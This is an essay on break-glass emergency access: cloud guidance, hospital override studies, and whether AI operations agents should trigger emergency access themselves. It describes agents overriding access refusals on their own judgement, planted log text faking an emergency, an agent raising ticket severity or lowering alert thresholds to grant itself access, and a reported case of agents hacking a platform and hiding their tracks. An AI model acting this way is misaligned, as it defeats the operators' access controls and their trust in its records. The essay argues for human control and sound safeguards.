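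Break-glass credentials must not depend on the systems they are used to repair. Google warns against deriving them from single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many systems, unless the company has a simpler replacement for it. Microsoft wants the authentication method to differ from the one administrators normally use, such as a physical security key if they usually approve sign-ins on a phone. It also wants emergency accounts exempted from policies that could block a sign-in, for example because the engineer is using an unfamiliar computer. The exemption removes a layer of protection, so the authentication method has to resist phishing. AWS advises creating the accounts and roles in advance, because the functions that create them may also be down.

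Deciding how long the credentials should last is harder. Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do, but Google calls them a "time bomb" if an outage outlasts them. If a company issues emergency credentials on a fixed schedule, an outage may also begin just before they expire. Google accepts longer lifetimes despite the risk, and Microsoft says the stored credential must not expire at all. The shop can still limit each use. The key in the engineer's drawer might work all year, while each session she opens with it ends after 30 minutes and she has to present the key again to continue.

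Every use should immediately alert other people. Microsoft provides a rule that raises a highest-severity alert after a single sign-in. AWS's implementation steps include notifying the security team of activity outside a declared emergency. The AWS rule produces fewer alarms, but an attacker who waits for a real outage, or causes one, would not trigger it. The shop should use Microsoft's rule and send the alert straight to people, since some operations agents have permission to close alerts.

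Emergency sessions are hard to record fully. Barrett and colleagues note that logging the start of an open-ended session reveals little about what the person did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record typed commands. They prefer small, specific commands, because a log entry for "restore payment timeout to previous value" describes the whole action. The shop should also store the log where the emergency account cannot edit it, as AWS does by sending it to a separate account.

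After someone uses break-glass access, another person has to review the record. Microsoft asks reviewers to decide whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then to compare the person's actions with what the situation required. At Google, according to Barrett and colleagues, a team may go through the past week's break-glass events at its regular meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a resource they probably don't need, or when the ordinary tools are inadequate. If engineers break the glass every week to restore a setting, the company should build a normal, safer way to do it.

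Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends replacing the credentials every 90 days, and immediately when staff change. Replacing them after each use also makes sense, because a password that someone typed on a borrowed laptop may no longer be secret.

Finally, people have to practise, because an untested account may turn out to be disabled or its alert may not work. Microsoft calls for a drill at least every 90 days in which authorised staff sign in, carry out an administrative task and confirm that the alert arrives. Google sets a minimum frequency for exercises, but a team lead can excuse someone who regularly does equivalent work. Engineers under stress during an outage may fail to get in with an unfamiliar tool even though it works, so Google built an emergency mode into the browser extensions its staff already use. Responders also need a way to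 talk to each other if the company's chat service is down or an attacker is reading it. They have traditionally used telephone conferences, but many of these now run over the internet.

### From optimistic security to emergency levels

Researchers had been questioning strict access control long before cloud providers wrote this guidance. Povey (1999) observed in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* that security systems are designed to reduce the risk of allowing access but rarely account for the risk of refusing it. Povey proposed an "optimistic" system, based on the assumption that people have good reasons for what they do, with the means to audit their actions and recover when that assumption is wrong. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes too little access as effectively a denial of service against the people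 trying to do their jobs.

Trusting people with break-glass access is reasonable when someone can undo any damage they do. For example, a colleague can correct a payment timeout that an engineer set wrongly. However, if the engineer copies the customer database to her own computer, an audit can identify her but cannot make the data secret again.

In *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, Brucker and Petritsch (2009) described the usual practice of the time as four steps: preparing emergency accounts, distributing them, monitoring their use and cleaning up afterwards. They objected that someone could lose or steal such accounts, and that keeping the emergency mode separate from the ordinary policy made it hard to analyse in advance what people could do. Their alternative builds the emergency rights into the policy.

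Write p ⊑ q if policy q allows everything that policy p allows. If p_reg is the regular policy and P is the set of all possible policies, the emergency levels are:

L = {p ∈ P | p_reg ⊑ p and p ≠ p_reg}

Each level therefore keeps every normal right and adds others. A separate policy determines who may switch levels on and off. When someone makes a request, the system checks the regular policy first and then the active levels, starting with stricter levels before moving to the wider ones that contain them. It uses the first policy that allows the request and refuses the request if none does.

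The shop might have two levels of break-glass access. One lets the engineer on call restore a checkout setting to its value in the previous release, and a wider one lets her edit any checkout setting. If both are active, correcting the payment timeout falls under the narrow level, but changing the bank details requires the wide one. Each level can have its own duties, which Brucker and Petritsch call obligations. The narrow level might require a log entry and a written reason, and the wide level might also alert two managers.

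The system can also prompt the person to confirm. It shows her what she is not normally permitted to do, why, and what could go wrong. She accepts responsibility by going ahead. Brucker and Petritsch want this to be part of ordinary work, so that a refusal comes with an option to override it.

The model refuses access if the system cannot carry out an obligation, so a broken log server could block the emergency path during an outage. The shop could avoid this by writing the record locally and forwarding it later. An override button solves the problem of an approver who is asleep, but people can't reach it if they can't sign in, so the shop still needs a prepared account. Brucker and Petritsch's claim that their approach makes prepared accounts unnecessary is true only while the access system is running.

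Povey's system and the emergency levels are both based on the principle that accountability afterwards can replace permission in advance. This works only if someone checks what people did, and hospitals have tested that for years.

### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals have a strong reason to let staff override access rules. A patient may arrive unconscious in a department that has never treated them, and the doctor will need their record at once. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, explains that care is too unpredictable for strict rules, and that in a crisis having the information takes precedence over privacy.

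Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. They concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions, and that the log was too large to audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports figures from a Norwegian study, probably the same one. About 45% of users authorised themselves to open records, and they opened about half of 100,000 patients' records this way.

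Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* ("Access control in electronic patient records"), reports more detailed counts from Rostad's thesis, covering one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. The hospitals had two kinds of override. Staff used the general one, for legitimate needs that the access rules had not foreseen, 54,096 times, which was 17% of all the times they opened a record. They used the other, for true emergencies, 67 times.

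Staff therefore used the general override about 800 times as often as the emergency one. According to Hystad, emergency access in such systems usually requires users to state a reason and retype their password, and it may give them only part of the record for a limited time. These safeguards probably discouraged casual use, but staff also had an easier override. Without it, they might have used emergency access in many of the 54,096 cases.

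These counts also determine whether anyone can review the record. If a reviewer spends one minute on each use, 67 uses take little more than an hour, while the 54,096 uses take about 900 hours, a month's work for roughly six people. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* similarly found that, at a large hospital, auditing every override was unfeasible and checking even a few percent was a very large job.

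Asking users for a reason did not help much once overriding had become routine. Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where overrides accounted for about 15% of opened documents. A third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Of 17 frequent users interviewed, about half found the override irritating and the rest said they had got used to it. This resembles the approval fatigue of developers who click through an agent's prompts, although the hospital's users were approving their own access.

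Eight years after the study by Rostad and Edsberg, Hystad questioned panels of users and system managers over several rounds and drew reports from a hospital trust's record database. Hystad found that the access rules still did not match the way staff treated patients, so staff had to override them constantly, and nobody systematically followed up the resulting logs.

Software can reduce the work of reviewing. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that Hystad describes, a program compared about 7.3 million record openings with patterns that might indicate snooping. It gave 150 an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 to department heads. People can review 150 cases, but these numbers don't show how much misuse the program missed.

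Accountability can also deter people from doing what they should. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the log had stopped them in this way. An engineer who expects a hostile review might similarly leave the checkout broken until a manager wakes up. The shop should tell its engineers in advance that it will not punish an honest use of the emergency path, even if the repair proves unnecessary.

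The same habit appears with medicines. Many hospitals store drugs in locked electronic cabinets, and an override lets a nurse take one before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, found several studies describing unnecessary overrides in non-urgent cases. The causes included queues at the cabinet and confusion about when overrides were allowed. One suggested remedy was for prescribers to write orders promptly so that nurses would not need overrides.

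Hospitals are an imperfect guide to production systems. Refusing a doctor access can kill a patient, so hospitals accept more overrides than an online shop should, and a hospital has far more staff opening records than a shop has engineers changing settings. But the causes of overuse are similar in both. Barrett and colleagues warn that break-glass use can become routine, and AWS describes engineers who use the emergency path because it is easier than submitting a normal change. Rostad's main remedy was to fit the ordinary rules to the work. The shop can do this by giving engineers a quick normal route for common repairs and reserving the emergency path for the rest. The emergency path can be simple to operate, as Google recommends, as long as every use leads to a conversation the next day.

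### Taking over when the agents fail

Break-glass access used to be mainly for when sign-in and approval systems failed. A company that relies on operations agents also needs it for when the agents fail, for example because the model provider has an outage or the agents start making things worse. *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley, 2022) explains that even with ordinary automation, some changes during an incident need a person with direct access, who may then make mistakes.

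AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* tells companies to list every critical process that depends on agents and write manual instructions for the most important ones first. A runbook for the checkout might contain the following.

| Part of the runbook | In the checkout case |
|---|---|
| When to use it | Payments are failing, and the agent has been unavailable for five minutes |
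| Steps | Find the latest release, compare the payment settings before and after it, restore the old value, and watch the failure rate |
| Access | An emergency account that can edit checkout settings, and the location of its key |
| People to call | The payments engineer on call, a backup, and the bank's support desk |
| Expected time | 15 minutes, after which the engineer undoes the whole release |
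| When to return to the agent | Someone has found out why it failed and tested it on a harmless task |

AWS considers it the most dangerous mistake to store these instructions in a system that doesn't work without the agents. Engineers who normally ask the agent to find a runbook might discover that none of them knows where the file is. AWS wants the instructions kept in a separate, reliable place, with offline copies for the people on call. The tools the instructions mention should also be usable without the agents. If engineers read the logs only through the agent, they need another way to read them.

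People spend less time arguing when the conditions for taking over from an agent are clear. AWS suggests taking over when the agent error rate stays above 50% for 15 minutes, or when the agents' infrastructure is completely down for five. Both conditions detect an agent that has stopped working, but an agent that makes harmful changes may report no errors. The shop should add a condition that it can measure without the agent, such as payments still failing ten minutes after the agent reported a repair.

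People also lose the ability to take over if they never do the work. AWS warns against procedures that only one or two people can carry out. It recommends talking through the runbook every quarter and running it twice a year in a test environment. If the agent handles every ordinary outage, those drills may be the only practice a new engineer gets, and the most important repairs seem to need practice more than twice a year.

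People can also lose their emergency access. Least privilege encourages companies to remove rights that nobody uses, and a good emergency account is almost never used. An agent assigned to clean up dormant accounts would have an obvious reason to delete it. Microsoft requires companies to exclude emergency credentials from automated cleanup, and AWS recommends a company-wide rule that blocks anyone from deleting or changing the emergency roles. That rule should also apply to agents.

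### Who can stop an agent

During an emergency, an engineer may have to stop an agent before repairing anything. If she sets a payment timeout to 3,000 milliseconds while a malfunctioning agent is still running, the agent may change it back. She should first revoke the agent's write access, then end its run, and then start the repair.

The first engineer to notice a problem should be able to stop any agent immediately, without anyone else's approval, even if she cannot approve the agent's repairs. A mistaken stop usually just causes a delay, which is less serious than the damage a mistaken approval can do to the live system. Stopping an agent while it is moving customer records between databases can still do harm, so the runbook should list the jobs that a person needs to take over immediately after a stop.

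Finding and revoking each grant takes time when many agents are running. Brucker and Petritsch briefly describe emergency policies that reduce rights instead of extending them. The system then allows an action only if the regular policy allows it and no active emergency policy forbids it. The shop could prepare an emergency policy that blocks every agent from writing but not from reading. Activating it would restrict all the agents at once, including any whose grants the engineer doesn't know about. However, a service that checks tokens without consulting the policy would keep accepting them until they expired.

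The shop also has to decide who can turn the agents back on. Many people should be able to activate the restriction, but only the person leading the response should be able to lift it, and only after someone has checked what the agents changed. No agent should be able to lift it, even if the shop lets agents use break-glass access.

The switch that stops the agents must work when the sign-in service is down, because that failure may lock out the engineers while the agents' credentials still work. An engineer whose emergency account can only edit checkout settings could not stop the agents. She also needs the right to block them at the configuration store, using an identity separate from theirs. If a supplier runs the agents, the block has to be in the shop's own account, so that she can apply it without waiting for the supplier's support desk.

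## Whether an agent should be allowed to trigger break-glass itself

At 02:15, the checkout agent has found the incorrect timeout setting, the on-call engineer hasn't answered, and the shop is still losing sales. An engineer could use break-glass access here. Whether an agent should be able to do the same depends on which of three powers people mean.

| Power | In the checkout case | Who decides that the change may happen |
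|---|---|---|
| Raising the alarm | The agent has the engineer and her backup called, with the request ready to accept | The person who answers |
| Running a prepared action | The old timeout comes back because payments have failed for ten minutes and nobody has answered | The people who wrote that rule before the outage |
| Overriding a refusal | The access system refuses write access, and the agent takes it anyway because it judges the outage serious enough | The agent |

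Few people would object to an agent raising the alarm. It is worth doing well because much of the delay at night comes from the engineer having to wake up, sign in and work out what has happened. The agent can have the exact change, the evidence and the previous release's settings ready before she signs in. When Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission, it raises the alarm and goes no further.

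The main drawback is false alarms, because people learn to ignore an agent that keeps waking them unnecessarily. The shop's ordinary monitoring should also still be able to alert the engineer directly, in case a planted message convinces the agent that nothing is wrong.

### Is a prepared action break-glass at all?

A prepared action has prior approval, so it isn't break-glass access, which by definition skips that step. Someone at the shop approved the repair, perhaps months earlier, and set a condition for it. Google Cloud's self-elevation for agents has much the same structure.

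A prepared action arguably does count as break-glass. Brucker and Petritsch call their model break-glass, and its emergency levels also consist of rights written beforehand. A prepared action also runs without anyone reviewing the circumstances at the time, and the access system would have refused the same change before the emergency.

The best way to tell an ordinary access rule from an override is to check who establishes that there is an emergency. If the access system measures the failure rate itself, the agent's opinion of the outage doesn't affect access, and the shop has an ordinary rule with an unusual condition. If the agent decides whether the condition is met, the shop has built an override, even if it permits only a few actions.

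An ordinary access rule and one that lets an agent trigger break-glass itself can look almost identical in a policy file. Suppose the rule reads "during a severity 1 incident, the agent may restore checkout settings". If only the monitoring system or a person can set the severity, this is an ordinary rule. If the agent can raise the ticket's severity from 3 to 1, it can declare the emergency that gives it access.

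Companies review each use of break-glass access but rarely each use of an ordinary rule, so the label also affects whether a prepared action gets reviewed. A prepared action deserves an alert and a next-day review even though someone approved it in advance, because its author could only guess at the circumstances in which it would be used.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for consultation. The draft describes how the company wants its MAI models to behave, and it leaves little room for overrides. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that a model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) adds that the models would have to treat any violation of the code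 as a failure. An agent that broke the rules to get the checkout working would therefore have failed, even if it saved many sales.

An agent that got around an access refusal would very probably break Microsoft's humanist AI code. The code comes first in the chain of command, followed by the policies of the operator (the organisation that builds on the model) and then the wishes of the user. Models have to stay within the bounds that operators set and may not widen their own goals, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). In the checkout case, the shop is the operator and its access policy is one of those bounds. If nobody lifts it, the agent has to leave the checkout broken.

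Other clauses close some of the obvious workarounds. An agent cannot hand the forbidden step to a helper, because helpers must work under limits at least as strict. Web pages, files and tool results carry no authority by default, so a log entry about an emergency would not change what the agent may do. Autonomous work also has an agreed stopping point. A model that reaches it needs new authorisation to continue, and Hennis mentions no exception for an outage still in progress.

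A prepared action seems compatible with the draft, since the operator writes the rule and the model stays within it. But under the draft, models should tell people about lasting operations before running them, so the shop's alert would have to go out before the change.

For now, the code is a statement of intent. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft was not yet training models on it and planned a revised version for the end of the year to guide development from 2027. The code also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so it may not apply to the model behind an operations agent on Microsoft's cloud.

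Training a model to accept refusals is useful, but the access system still has to enforce them. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence and not as a control. Silverlock says more bluntly that a limit that exists only in a model's instructions is not a boundary, because someone can talk their way past it.

### The case against an override

Letting an agent override a refusal removes the second judgement from the requests that most need one. In the earlier illustration, 10 of 10,000 requests were dangerous, and Anthropic's classifier refused 49 requests, about 9 of which were dangerous. An agent with an override would choose which of those 49 to carry out, and a request from that group was about 180 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random from all 10,000.

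A company might reasonably allow an action when nobody answers but forbid it after a person has refused. An engineer who sleeps through a call has formed no opinion of the repair, whereas one who answers "no" may know about the bank's server move. Allowing the action when nobody answers still carries a risk, because an attacker who can cause an outage may also be able to flood the engineer's phone.

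Emergencies are easy to fake, as the faked ones in *NetInjectBench* show. If an agent can trigger break-glass itself, an attacker who fools the agent no longer has to fool an approver as well. The attacker also learns what to write, because any text that makes an outage sound worse makes the agent more likely to use its elevated access.

Hospital staff routinely overrode access rules even though they had to explain themselves later, and an agent faces no penalty for a false declaration. The shop can hold a manager responsible for switching the override on, which may make the manager careful about allowing it but cannot make the agent careful about using it at 02:15. A review can lead the shop to withdraw the power or the developer to retrain the model, but only after the damage is done.

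The review also depends on an accurate record. BNN Bloomberg reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and had at times tried to cover their tracks. That was not a break-glass case, but if agents sometimes hide what they did, a company should hesitate to rely on log review as a safeguard. At the least, the log has to come from systems that the agent cannot write to.

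Review may come too late even when the record is perfect. Silverlock points out that an agent with a database connection and internet access can read a table and send the data out before a control designed for human speed has finished sampling the traffic. If an alert takes five minutes to wake an engineer, an agent making one call every two seconds will already have made about 150 calls.

### How often a declared emergency would be real

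Suppose that 1 incident in 1,000 is a true emergency, where serious damage will follow unless somebody acts before a person can respond. The agent recognises 95% of these emergencies and wrongly declares one in 1% of the other incidents. These figures are invented, but many engineers would be pleased with an agent this accurate.

Out of 100,000 incidents, 100 are true emergencies and the agent declares 95 of them. Of the other 99,900, it wrongly declares 999. The share of its declarations that are true is:

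95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

So about 9% of the declared emergencies are real, and the agent makes roughly ten false declarations for every real emergency it declares. This is because ordinary incidents outnumber emergencies so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces most of the declarations.

Catching more real emergencies would barely help, because even if the agent caught all 100, only 9% of its declarations would be true. Reducing false declarations would help far more. If the agent falsely declared an emergency in one of every 1,000 ordinary incidents instead of one in 100, nearly half its declarations would be true. For nine in ten to be true, the rate would have to fall to about one in 9,500. A company with 1,000 incidents a year would need many years of records to confirm a rate that low.

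The result also depends on how common emergencies are. If the shop called in the agent only for incidents its monitoring had already marked severe, and 1 in 20 of those was a true emergency, about 83% of the agent's emergency declarations would be correct at the same error rates. Much of that accuracy would come from the monitoring filtering out less serious incidents first.

This arithmetic assumes there is no attacker. The 1% is an average over ordinary incidents, but someone who finds a message that reliably fools the agent can make it declare an emergency whenever they like.

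### What waiting costs

An override can be worth having even if most declarations are false, as long as mistakes are cheap and delays are expensive. Suppose the shop loses $200 for every minute that payments fail, and a person takes 30 minutes to wake up and decide. Waiting through a true emergency then costs $6,000. For simplicity, assume that waiting through a false one costs nothing and that the agent's action fixes a true one immediately.

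When the agent declares an emergency, it has an 8.7% chance of being right. The expected cost of waiting is 8.7% of $6,000, or about $520. The expected cost of acting depends on how much a mistaken action would cost.

| Action | Cost if there is no emergency | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore one timeout | $100, for an engineer to check it next day | About $90 | About $520 |
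| Undo the whole release | $2,000, in lost features and repeated work | About $1,830 | About $520 |
| Switch to another bank account | $50,000, in payments sent to a thief | About $45,700 | About $520 |

Acting is better only for the timeout. In general, if p is the chance that a declaration is true, W the cost of waiting through a true emergency and H the cost of a wrong action, acting is better when:

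p × W > (1 − p) × H

With these numbers, letting the agent act breaks even when a wrong action costs about $570 on average. A cautious company might set the limit lower, because an average doesn't show how bad the rare worst case is. Suppose an agent that can choose any action usually does $100 of damage when it is wrong, but one mistake in 200 destroys the order history, at a cost of $500,000. Its average mistake then costs about $2,600, and the shop should wait. If the same agent could only restore a timeout, its average mistake would fall well below the limit. The case for letting it act therefore depends mostly on removing the worst actions from its reach, which an open-ended override doesn't do.

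W covers only the time between when the agent could act and when a person would. Anything that gets a person to act sooner reduces W, including a well-prepared request. If the wait fell from 30 minutes to 10, W would be $2,000 and the break-even point for a mistake would drop to about $190.

Paying to bring people in sooner makes more financial sense for a larger business. At 1,000 incidents a year, this shop has one true emergency, and cutting the wait to ten minutes would save it $4,000, which would not pay for a second engineer on call every night. A company that loses $20,000 a minute would save $400,000 from the same emergency and could afford to keep an engineer awake overnight. The pressure to let agents act alone is therefore strongest at small companies, which may also be the least able to test an agent or recover from its mistakes.

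### Emergencies that threaten safety

The question is easier when only money is at stake. If rising pressure in a water system could burst a main within five minutes, it would be hard to defend a rule that made the agent wait for an engineer to wake up.

But access that lets an agent prevent harm can also let it cause harm. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that an attacker who took over an agent with broad permission to manage water systems could push chlorine to toxic levels or trigger pressure failures. It wants explicit limits to define the agent's authority, so that the agent keeps the reservoirs between two levels, never exceeds a given pressure, and calls a person for anything outside those bounds.

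The agent can already lower the pressure within the limits, so it would need emergency power only to exceed them, where a mistake could be as deadly as the emergency. If W and H are both measured in lives, the agent's false declarations matter more than they did for the shop, and high stakes alone don't justify an override.

### Automatic failover as a precedent

Companies already let software act in emergencies without human approval. In automatic failover, for example, a monitor checks the main database every few seconds. After several missed replies, it promotes a standby database and redirects traffic to it. This changes a live system, but most engineers would think it reckless to wait for someone to approve it.

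Supporters of agent overrides can fairly ask why a simple script may trigger failover when a far more capable model may not. Text in a log cannot change what the script does, because it responds to one measured condition with one action that engineers have rehearsed. Failover supports letting agents trigger prepared actions, but it is a weak precedent for letting an agent decide both what counts as an emergency and how to respond.

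A well-known fault in failover also shows why even a simple signal that nobody has tampered with needs confirmation before a machine acts on it alone. If the network between the monitor and the main database breaks, a healthy database looks dead. The monitor promotes the standby, and two databases then accept orders independently. Engineers reduce this risk by requiring several monitors in different places to agree, and by cutting off the old database before the new one starts.

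The best argument for a true override is that nobody can anticipate every emergency. A fixed list covers only the ones someone thought of, and an agent may understand a new one and have a fix ready. Access rules are also sometimes wrong, as the many harmless requests that automated reviewers refuse suggest. Eventually, an agent that obeys a mistaken refusal will let a business suffer needlessly.

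This drawback is real, but the agent's judgement has the shortest track record in unfamiliar emergencies. A real but unfamiliar emergency may also look very much like an invented one, since neither resembles anything the company has seen.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that models now judge requests better than tired people do. That is a good reason to have a separate automated reviewer approve some requests at night, but it doesn't justify letting the agent making a request overrule whoever refused it.

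### A design between the two

A company can get much of the benefit of fast action without an override. The design has five parts.

An independent signal has to confirm the emergency. In the earlier illustration, suppose a second system confirms 90% of the true emergencies that the agent declares and wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones. Of the 1,094 declarations, it would confirm about 86 true ones and 20 false ones, so 81% of the confirmed declarations would be true. The shop would then break even if a wrong action cost about four times as much as waiting. But if the second system reads the same logs as the agent, the same planted text may mislead both. If it confirmed half the false declarations, only about 15% of the confirmed ones would be true.

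The list of actions has to be short, and someone must be able to reverse each of them. A reversible action can still do harm. For example, if the latest release closed a security hole, an attacker might stage an outage to get the agent to restore the previous version, which would reopen the hole. The owner should leave out any setting whose old value would be dangerous.

When an agent triggers a prepared action, people must be alerted immediately and be able to stop it. For cases where people have to take over from a failed agent, AWS recommends alerts that name the exact conditions that have been met. Alerts about prepared actions should do the same, because an engineer who has just woken up can check "no successful payment for ten minutes" faster than "emergency declared".

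A cap on how often the actions can run should cover all the company's agents together. If 40 agents run on the same model and one message fools them all, a cap of one action per agent per night would still allow 40 wrong actions. With a shared cap of one action a night, however, a second real emergency that night has to wait for a person.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the conditions, including the rule itself and everything that feeds into it, such as alert thresholds, ticket severity and the list of people to call. This is easy to get wrong. Even a Reader-level Azure SRE Agent can change monitoring settings, so if the confirming signal came from those monitors, a misled agent could lower a threshold and set off the alert it needed.

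The design stops working if the access system is down, because nothing can then check the conditions. Silverlock recommends that such systems fail closed, meaning that they block an agent when the system cannot reach a decision. That is right here too, because people have their own emergency accounts for such an outage, and the agent can still read logs and call the people who hold them.

### The checkout repair with nobody awake

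For the online shop, one prepared action might be to restore a card-payment timeout to its value in the previous release. The access system runs the action only if every condition in the table holds.

| Condition | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Most payments have failed for ten minutes | The bank's own count, and a test purchase made from outside the shop |
| A release in the past hour changed the timeout | The history in the configuration store |
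| The engineer and her backup have had five minutes to answer | The paging service |
| Nobody has refused the repair | The record of the request |
| The payments team has not put a hold on its settings | The flag it sets when the bank announces work |
| No agent has changed the checkout in the past hour | The checkout's activity log |
| No prepared action has run in the past 24 hours | The access system's own record |

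The sixth condition prevents a loop in which one agent's bad repair causes the emergency that allows the next.

At 02:11 the agent files its request, and the paging service calls both people with a message that the old timeout will return at 02:16 unless one of them presses "stop". Neither answers. At 02:16 the access system confirms that all seven conditions hold and resets the timeout to 3,000 milliseconds itself, so the agent never receives write access. If failures have not dropped by 02:21, the system changes the timeout back to 30 and does not try again. Either way, the calls continue until somebody answers.

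If a person had made the decision at 02:41, the shop would have lost another 25 minutes of sales, or $5,000 at the rate in the illustration. The agent contributed the diagnosis by choosing this action from a list that might also include restarting the service and adding servers. If the conditions alone could always determine the right action, the shop would not need an AI model for this, and a script would be safer.

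Suppose the agent believes the planted message about a backup bank address. No prepared action involves bank details, so its request waits for a person, however urgent the agent makes it sound. An attacker could instead submit thousands of payments with invalid cards to make the checkout look broken, but the test purchase would still succeed, so the first condition would not be met. Even an attacker who got past every condition could only restore the timeout the shop used the day before.

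This design can still lead to mistakes that a person would avoid. If the bank is moving its servers and the payments team forgot to set the flag, the system will change a setting that the bank had asked the shop to leave alone. An engineer who had heard about the move would have pressed "stop". The design also doesn't handle faults that nobody listed. If an expired certificate is blocking the payments, the shop waits for a person, loses its $6,000, and can add a prepared action the next day.

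Before switching the rule on, the shop could spend some months recording when it would have acted, without letting it act. Engineers could compare each entry with what they did that night. At about ten false declarations a year, this would give an early idea of how well the conditions filter them out. It would show almost nothing about true emergencies, because the shop expects only one a year. The engineers would have to stage some in a test environment, and they should include a few in which the logs contain false information.
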